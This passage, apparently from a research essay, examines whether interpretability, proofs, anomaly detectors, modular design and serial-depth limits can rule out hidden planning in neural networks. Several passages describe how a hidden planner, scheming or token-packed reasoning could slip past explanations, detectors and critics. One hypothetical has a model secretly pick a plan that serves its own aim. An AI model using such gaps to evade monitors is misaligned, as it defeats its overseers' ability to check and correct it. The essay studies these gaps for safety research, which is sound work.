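| How many circuits give the right output on one input? | #P-complete |
| Do some k neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| On one input, does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete, but manageable for a small group |
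| Find a circuit for one input with at least one neuron that it can't do without | Efficient |

For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and nearly all computer scientists expect that no such method exists. When a circuit has to work on all inputs, even checking a proposed circuit is hard. Counting circuits (#P) is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Adolfi and colleagues also show that these problems remain hard for shallow networks, and that for many of them even approximate answers are hard to compute.

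The question about overlap comes closest to exclusivity. In the toy network, every sufficient circuit includes at least one of v₁, v₂ and v₃, so removing all three leaves nothing that can compute x₂. Showing the same for a known planner would establish that every way of producing the behaviour uses some part of it. This still wouldn't prove exclusivity, because a second planner could share one neuron with the first and otherwise work differently.

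The question about removing neurons is more practical to answer. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can test the effect of removing each one on a given input. This would expose any backup arrangement within the group, but researchers would first have to choose the right 20 neurons.

These worst-case results show that any efficient method would fail on some networks, but not that it would fail on networks trained on text. Software often solves large NP-complete problems when the instances have helpful structure, and Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate some circuit questions into a form such software accepts. Trained networks might have helpful structure too. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often return unfaithful circuits and give different results under different settings. But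 this is only weak evidence that the problem is intrinsically hard, because a crude method can fail on an easy problem.

They also explain well why those methods succeed as often as they do. A common approach removes one part at a time and keeps the removal if the behaviour barely changes. This suits the easy problem in the last row of the table well. The resulting circuit has at least one essential part but may contain many unnecessary ones, and the method doesn't search for alternative circuits.

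Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain uninterpreted. The difficulty there must lie partly in recognising what the parts do, since exhaustive search over circuits isn't the obstacle.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation that isn't unique might still be worth having, because it can make a proof about the network much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this on 151 one-layer transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

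The networks all work in much the same way. Each has a single attention head that attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the numbers are 40, 37, 37 and 37, the 40 gets 3.4³ ≈ 40 times as much attention as each 37, or about 93% of the total.

A proof here is a calculation on the network's weights that gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The simplest one runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. Gross and colleagues shortened it by using the fact that the attention head computes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them, so checking only those inputs is enough. Even shorter proofs use the fact that small numbers get little attention, and assume the worst about them as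 a group instead of checking each one.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The networks are just as accurate in the last row as in the first. The guarantee shrinks because the explanation is incomplete, and a valid proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing, as Brinkmann and colleagues used it on the path-finding network, is less strict because it replaces unexplained activity with activity from other real inputs.

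Pessimal ablation is attractive because its accuracy guarantee holds even if the unexplained part of the model contains a hidden planner. The proof covers the worst effect that part could have on accuracy. But the proof doesn't show that no planner is there, since a guarantee of 95.3% is compatible with any number of mechanisms that never push accuracy below that.

A more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee for the same amount of work. Some of the short proofs treat the attention pattern as having a single component, which depends on the size of the number. This component is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the guarantees tended to be tighter in the networks where it dominated more.

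The remainder causes disproportionate trouble. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each close to a simple form. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They had no explanation of why the errors don't build up, short of multiplying out the matrices.

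In a deep network, this problem gets worse with every layer. Suppose that an explanation of how a model chooses "an" has an error of at most 0.05 at some layer, and that each of the next ten layers can enlarge an error by a factor of up to 1.5. The error could shift the final scores by

0.05 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 2.9

If "an" leads "a" by 2 points, the explanation doesn't prove that the model will choose "an". With a growth factor of 1.4, the largest shift would be about 1.4, which is smaller than the lead, so the proof would succeed. The actual shift might be only 0.1 because errors often cancel, but the proof has to hold even if they don't.

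This example is also optimistic, because the error enters only once. If every layer added another 0.05 before enlarging the total, the shift could reach about 11.4. Current dictionaries leave far more unexplained than this; the Haiku transcoder leaves out about a fifth of the variance. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens instead.

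### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which funded that work, has made such estimates its main goal. Let M be a model, x an input, and C a function that equals 1 if the model's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The Center wants to estimate

E[C(M(x))]

which is how often the model causes a catastrophe. Testing the model on random inputs works badly for rare failures. If one input in a billion triggers a catastrophe, a million tests will show none 99.9% of the time. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes calculating the estimate from the model's structure instead.

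These calculations assume that two things are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. For example, suppose that a catastrophe requires two internal conditions, each of which occurs on one input in 100,000. Without further information, the estimate is one in 10 billion. If someone then discovers that the same feature triggers both conditions, the estimate rises to as much as one in 100,000. A heuristic explanation supplies the structure needed for such corrections. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm, not a person, would use it to make the estimate.

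An explanation could also help detect unfamiliar mechanisms without a list of them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which the model does well for a "different reason" than the one that explains its good average performance. Suppose the known path P explains why a model normally chooses the right article. If the model correctly chooses "an" in a legal document while P is inactive, a detector would flag the output, and researchers would learn that something like path Q exists. They would have to examine only the prompts the model actually receives, rather than every possible prompt in advance.

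This proposal depends on several assumptions. In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, Paul Christiano describes two as bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding one for a neural network's behaviour is feasible. He considers the first very likely, noting that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern in their computations. He puts the probability of the second below 50%. It requires that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than training a network to produce it.

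*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of a model's good performance might leave out scheming that doesn't affect performance. An explanation could leave out a redundant planner in the same way. If P is active and fully accounts for the choice of "an", the explanation can omit Q, and the detector would not flag the output. It would find Q only on inputs where P alone doesn't explain the result. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

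Another assumption is that "different reason" has a precise meaning. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) acknowledges that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and says that work on it is mostly on hold. The Center is working on estimation first.

Researchers have made real progress on estimation, though on simple networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes a method that tracks an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For wide networks with random weights, it clearly outperforms sampling. The Center regards these networks as the base case and expects trained ones to be much harder. *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work on rare outputs of transformers with one to four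 layers, in which methods that used the weights beat simple sampling but not the best methods that treated the model as a black box. Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a simpler anomaly detector that compares each new input with a trusted set of examples where the model is known to behave normally. It measures how much the model's responses to the new input and the trusted examples depend on the same parameters, and treats little overlap as a sign of an unusual mechanism. The method requires no explanation of how the model works, but it would count a second planner as normal if that planner was active on the trusted examples.

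Cryptographic theory also suggests that someone could build a network with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would find. The Center hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as it forms during training.

### Certifying one bounded property

Each successful guarantee in this area concerns a specific property with stated limits, such as accuracy on a fixed set of inputs. One comes fairly close to addressing whether anything outside a known circuit matters. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit's output on chosen images to stay within a set tolerance of the whole network's output. This must hold even when the parts outside the circuit take any activity they could have across a specified region of inputs. They check this with a verifier, a program that proves statements about all the inputs in a region at once.

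In the invented network, path P would fail this test if the region included prompts about bankers. Setting Q to its "banker" activity would give "a" 6 points and "an" 3, so the output would change even though P was intact. The test would show that something outside P matters, even if nobody had found Q.

Hadad and colleagues applied it to small image classifiers. Circuits found by ordinary patching met the condition between 33% and 63% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of patching. Their method produced circuits of similar size that always met it. On one dataset, their method took about 90 minutes per circuit, while ordinary patching took a tenth of a second. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

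A language model that passed such a test could still contain a second planner that is too weak to exceed the tolerance or active only outside the region. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know that the model will choose the right article on a certain class of documents, because the guarantee covers the output whatever produces it. But someone who wants to monitor every plan the model makes would need to know about the second planner, since it may affect other inputs even if it has no effect on the tested ones.

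Practical research is also moving away from complete accounts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards near-term safety work, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Neither task requires proof that a list of mechanisms is complete.

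Researchers can establish some limits on what a network can do without understanding its trained weights. For instance, a network's depth limits how many dependent steps it can take before it outputs anything, whatever mechanisms training has produced.

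## What an architecture can rule out by construction

Engineers can also restrict planning before training begins by choosing which components a system has, what each one can read and write, and how many steps it can compute before it must produce an output. These restrictions hold on every input, including untested prompts, whether or not anyone finds a feature or a circuit. But each one excludes only certain kinds of planning.

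### A planner that keeps a record

A warehouse robot might have a vision network that turns camera images into a map, a program that searches the map for routes, and a controller that drives whichever route the program sends. The program logs every route it considers, along with its cost. If the robot passes to the left of a shelf, the log might show that the left route had a cost of 14 and the right one 17, so an engineer can learn the plan and the alternative it was chosen over without decoding a network. The log is just as accurate on unusual inputs, where sparse dictionaries work worst.

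The best argument for modular design is that it can make a system's whole plan readable. When researchers say that Haiku planned to write "rabbit", they are inferring a plan from features and interventions, and they may have missed part of it. The robot's plan is a list of coordinates that the controller reads. This list is guaranteed to be the whole plan only if nothing but the search program can command the motors, the log is complete, and the controller follows the route it receives. Engineers can enforce these conditions with ordinary software, without understanding the vision network.

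Yann LeCun proposed a more general version in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, one module proposes a sequence of actions, a learned world model predicts the consequences, and a cost module scores them. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost and begins to carry it out. Engineers could log this search too, but the world model predicts abstract vectors, not images or sentences. They could see from the log which actions scored best and by how much. To learn what the system expected those actions to achieve, they would have to decode the vectors, as researchers must with an ordinary network.

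*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a language model writes a candidate plan, external critics check it for faults, and the model revises it until the critics accept it. If the critics are reliable, the loop is sound, meaning that every plan it outputs is valid. Completeness, which here means finding a plan whenever one exists, depends on whether the model ever proposes a suitable candidate.

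A sound critic rejects an invalid plan however capable the planner is, so the guarantee holds even though the claim in the paper's title that language models can't plan is out of date. The guarantee requires the critics to be external. In one experiment, GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it criticised its own answers than when it gave its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

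Soundness is a property of the plan and doesn't restrict how the model arrived at it. Suppose eight delivery schedules would satisfy every critic, and the language model works out that one of them also serves some aim of its own. It proposes that schedule, and the critics approve it. The log contains a valid schedule and no objections, although the model made the choice that mattered before the recorded process began. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that language models could help write the descriptions of the world that the critics use. People would check these descriptions, but any error they overlooked would weaken the guarantee of soundness.

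### Leela's search and Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero is the clearest real example of an explicit planner built around a component that also looks ahead. The engine explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that spends more time on moves that seem promising. The network judges what is promising. For each position it receives, its policy output gives every legal move a probability, and its value output predicts the result of the game. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose design Leela follows, repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

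Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average predicted result of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the move's probability from the policy output. N counts the search's visits to the current position, n counts its visits to the move, and c is a constant. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

An engineer could log every number in the engine's search. But when Jenner and colleagues ran the network without search, they found that it used information about later moves to choose the next one. The engine therefore looks ahead both in its search and inside the network, and only the search leaves a readable record.

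Leela's training rewards this ability because the policy output is trained to match the share of visits that the search gave each move in self-play games. The network receives only the current position, but its target reflects what the search found further ahead. Suppose a sacrifice looks bad until the third move, when it wins. The search will have found the win and given the sacrifice most of its visits, so a network that relies on surface features of the position will have a higher loss than one in which some part computes the continuation. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets.

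This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same network with and without search targets. Learned planning doesn't always require such targets, since the Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone. In LeCun's design, a fast module similarly learns to reproduce the actions that the slow search found, so the design might acquire a second planner in the same way.

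The probabilities (P) that the network assigns to moves also steer the search. Suppose that c is 2 and there are only two moves. A quiet move has P = 0.5 and Q = 0.5. The search hasn't yet tried the other move, a winning sacrifice, and provisionally sets its Q to 0.3. If the network gives the sacrifice a probability of 10%, the search first tries it after 8 visits to the quiet move. If the probability is 1%, that takes 187 visits. A search limited to 100 visits would therefore never try the sacrifice, and its log would accurately show that it hadn't.

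Sandmann and colleagues measured this effect on their forgotten puzzles, in which the network finds the winning move at an intermediate layer but outputs a safer one. With a budget of a single position, the engine plays the network's top move, so the explicit planner contributes nothing. With enough search, the engine recovers the solutions. One likely reason is that in 97% of these puzzles, the value output rates the position after the winning move above the position after the policy output's top move. But the engine needs more search to recover than it would with move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer helps the search.

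The log of such a search would record the sacrifice's low probability and the number of visits needed to overcome it, but not that the network had already found the winning line and then demoted it.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that training may produce an optimiser inside the network. Training searches for a network that scores well, and on varied tasks a network that itself searches for good actions may score better than one that stores a response to every situation. They call such an optimiser a mesa-optimizer and warn that its objective may differ from the one the designers trained it on. They also suggest that building an explicit search into the system might reduce the benefit of learned optimisation, since the network would have less left to do. Leela's built-in search evidently didn't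 remove the benefit of looking ahead within the network. But lookahead counts as optimisation in their sense only if the network compares options against an objective that it represents internally, and nobody has found such an objective in Leela's network.

### Control over actions and computation inside components

A modular design can guarantee that only the planner issues actions, or that no other component plans, and people easily confuse the two. The chess engine Leela meets the first guarantee because every move goes through the search. It doesn't meet the second, because the network that guides the search also looks ahead.

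The control guarantee is valuable even without the internal one. It gives engineers a single place to log, delay or block actions, and it rules out any action the planner has no command for. However, it restricts only the outputs that the designers count as actions. If the warehouse robot's vision network also writes status messages that staff read and act on, the network can influence events without sending anything to the motors.

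For the internal guarantee to hold as well, something must prevent each of the other components from planning.

| Component | Does the internal guarantee hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short hand-written cost function | Yes | A person can read the code and see that it doesn't consider future actions |
| Fixed table of chess openings | Yes | It may contain the results of earlier planning, but only looks them up |
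| Linear model that adds up weighted inputs | Yes | It has no intermediate steps in which to represent a future state |
| Leela's network | No | It looks ahead before it scores the moves |
| Language model that proposes plans | No | It can compare plans before it writes one |

The components that satisfy the guarantee are too simple for many jobs. A linear model can't turn camera images into a good map, and no hand-written program handles language as well as a language model. Once a designer uses a large network for one of these jobs, someone must again inspect the network to support the claim that it doesn't plan. The modular design still helps, because inspectors can skip the hand-written parts and concentrate on one network with a known role.

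Narrow interfaces can limit what a hidden planner accomplishes. If a component can return only one of 16 scores, each call carries at most 4 bits of information, so a thousand calls carry at most 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters of text. One call could do little more than favour or reject a single option, but a search that calls the component thousands of times gives it much more influence. Leela's network has a wide interface by this standard, since it returns a probability for every legal move in every position that the search examines. A component with a narrow interface may still be planning, because a long calculation could produce a single yes or no.

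A component without hidden memory can't build up a plan internally over several calls. This restriction matters because the Sokoban network carries much of its plan from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues argued that optimisation is less likely to develop in a system that can't store intermediate results, particularly if it runs for only a few steps. But a component without memory may still be able to work out a short plan from scratch on each call. It may also be able to store information elsewhere, for example by writing a file that it reads on the next call. Inspectors can at least check a readable file, whereas a file of activation vectors would be a form of hidden memory.

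### Limits on serial depth

The number of steps a network can take in sequence limits what even a large learned component can compute. The Sokoban network, for example, has only nine layers of computation between one move and the next. If each layer can extend a path by one square from each end, the network could join a path of about 18 squares before it moved. It could not complete a longer path until after that move.

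Because the network keeps its channels' values between moves, a calculation can continue from one move to the next, and after ten moves it may have passed through 90 layers. The six extra computation steps that improve the network's solve rate add 54 more layers before the first move. The limit of nine layers therefore applies only to computation that starts over at each move.

Written reasoning allows a language model to do a longer sequential calculation, because each run of the network can build on the tokens that earlier runs produced. A response of 1,000 tokens can contain a calculation 1,000 times as long as a single run, but each run's output reaches the next run's input only as text that people can read.

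Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this observation into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the steps in the longest chain where each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen side by side don't lengthen the chain. A neuron with four inputs, for example, needs four steps: one to multiply all the inputs by their weights, two to add the results in pairs, and one to apply its activation function. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain between two points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. It is at most 11,662 steps for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, and at most 4,490 for the smallest.

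These figures are upper bounds, because someone might find a shallower way to compute the same function. Definitions of depth must also exclude one trivial way of doing so, a gigantic table that lists the right output for every possible input. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, do so by allowing at most 10²⁶ operations. They estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

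depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual-stream vector and S is the number of tokens in the context, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160

Doubling the context adds only 60 steps. Changes to how the model passes information between runs matter far more.

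| Use of the 60-layer model | Longest opaque chain |
|---|---|
| It reasons in ordinary text, at any length | about 5,160 steps |
| It runs all its layers twice before writing each token | about 10,300 |
| It feeds its final activity back in as input 1,000 times before writing anything | about 5.2 million |
| It stores activation vectors as memories and reads them in later conversations | no fixed limit |

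The same calculation applies to groups of models and to explicit planners. If several models exchange text, the longest opaque chain is still a single run of one model, but if they exchange vectors, the chain can run through all of them. If LeCun's system predicts 50 steps ahead as a sequence of vectors, the opaque chain is about 50 times as long as one prediction. An engineer with a complete log of this search could still be unable to read most of the reasoning in it.

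### What a depth limit leaves open

A depth limit can rule out some planning. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, widely believed conjectures in complexity theory imply that low-depth circuits can't solve a general planning problem in which actions have uncertain results. They infer that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning in a single run. But "low" here means depth that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size, so the result doesn't establish which practical problems can be solved in the thousands of steps that real models have. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. That limit is real, but a fixed amount of computation can still be enough for a useful plan.

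Finding a plan can also take fewer steps than the plan contains. The path-finding network's main mechanism climbs one edge of the tree per layer. A network could climb faster if every node stored a record of a node above it. Each node would start with a record of its parent, then replace it with a copy of its parent's record, which identifies the node two edges up. Repeating this would double the distance each round, to four, eight and then sixteen edges. Four rounds would therefore be enough to trace a path that takes sixteen layers to climb one edge at a time. The path-finding network did something similar when it joined stretches of path that it had computed in parallel.

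Depth's biggest limitation for judging exclusivity is that two planners running side by side take no more serial steps than one. A model with a depth of 5,160 could contain one planner, twenty or none. Its estimated depth would be the same before training, when its weights were random and it couldn't plan. Depth limits how long any hidden chain of reasoning can be, but doesn't determine what the chain is about or whether the network uses it.

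The limit also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's outputs as readable if they first got their meaning from training on human-made material, such as text, code or images, and nobody has since added new symbols or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Reasoning that later becomes garbled through ordinary training still counts. This definition lets developers calculate the depth before they train a model, but a low figure is therefore no evidence that the model's written reasoning is honest or complete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that even a readable intermediate result is only a snapshot and may not reveal the algorithm that produced it.

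A definition could replace this requirement with a narrow interface, treating any point where the model outputs only a few bits as a break in the chain, but this is awkward. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy such a definition while reasoning in invented symbols that nobody understands. A model might also do most of its computation in one run and cache the results, so that later runs only read them out a few bits at a time. A tighter output limit could also increase the incentive to pack hidden information into each token.

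Depth has so far grown slowly in models with public weights. Sheffield and colleagues found no text-reasoning model among them with a depth above 17,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the deepest, but much of its depth comes from long chains of operations that do very little computing, and they regard counting these as a flaw in their definition of depth. Kimi K3's greater depth concerns them more because it comes from layers that normally carry information along the text in a hidden state.

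### Measuring what models do without writing

Depth calculations give a maximum. To measure how much a model actually does within it, researchers forbid written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) and ask for an immediate answer. One common test uses questions that require several facts in a row, called hops. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two hops, because the model must recall the age before it can find the element. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly.

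OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does much better. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and gave each to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times. Astra could often manage four or five hops, even when some of the facts were fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. One set of questions shows how performance falls as the chain grows. Each question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the namesake of a city's airport, and each question identifies the city less directly than the one before.

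| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| By its position on a named river | 70% | 0% |
| By its position on a river that runs through a named city | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with that city identified only as a physicist's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 50 attempts. The overall decline is clearer. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but it may sometimes have guessed correctly without taking every step. The test is also small and informal.

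A larger study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026), used 37 sets of tasks to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that Astra completes half the time without writing any reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few failures for a reliable estimate. Fitting a curve to the real short-answer results gave 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but this is a judgement because the result depends heavily on the imaginary tasks.

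Astra's performance also varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without error, but solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, a related number game. Someone who tested it only on number puzzles would badly underestimate how many dependent steps it can take.

### Why measured limits date quickly

Before Astra, the same researchers forecast from data up to April 2026 that these time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade (median forecast). Astra probably reached 7 minutes more than a year early and may already have reached 30. An argument that a certain plan is too long for a model to work out silently could therefore fail with the next release.

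Astra's architecture may be part of the explanation. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once before writing each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that reused layers simply add hidden computation before the next token, as extra ordinary layers would.

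Subramani suspects that loops help more than their depth alone would explain. A model might retrieve a certain kind of fact only at layer 20 but not work out which fact it needs until layer 40. An ordinary model would already have passed the layer it needs, while a looped model would reach it again on the next pass. If this happens, two models with equal depth could differ greatly in how many hops they can manage. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence instead, and no public experiment has separated the two explanations.

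Doubling a model's depth may matter a lot even if loops have no special benefit. Earlier results from the researchers who estimated Astra's time horizon suggested that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without writing. At that rate, doubling the depth would double the task length about 2.6 times, allowing tasks about six times as long. The researchers aren't confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating the same layers may help less than adding new ones. But in the same discussion, the researcher Geoffrey Irving reports that the circuit complexity experts he consulted agree that a depth limit has to be very low before it rules out much.

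A looped model's depth may also be adjustable. One research model trained with up to 32 loops could use 64 at inference, although other designs get worse beyond the number they were trained with. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the depth definition that Sheffield and colleagues use, notes that OpenAI's statement is consistent with a setting that is low now and easy to raise. A developer who relies on a depth limit would therefore need to state both the current setting and the highest one the model can use effectively.

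Test results can change even when the model and its depth stay the same. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%, so the baseline was not the limit of what the model could do. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, with almost no increase in serial depth.
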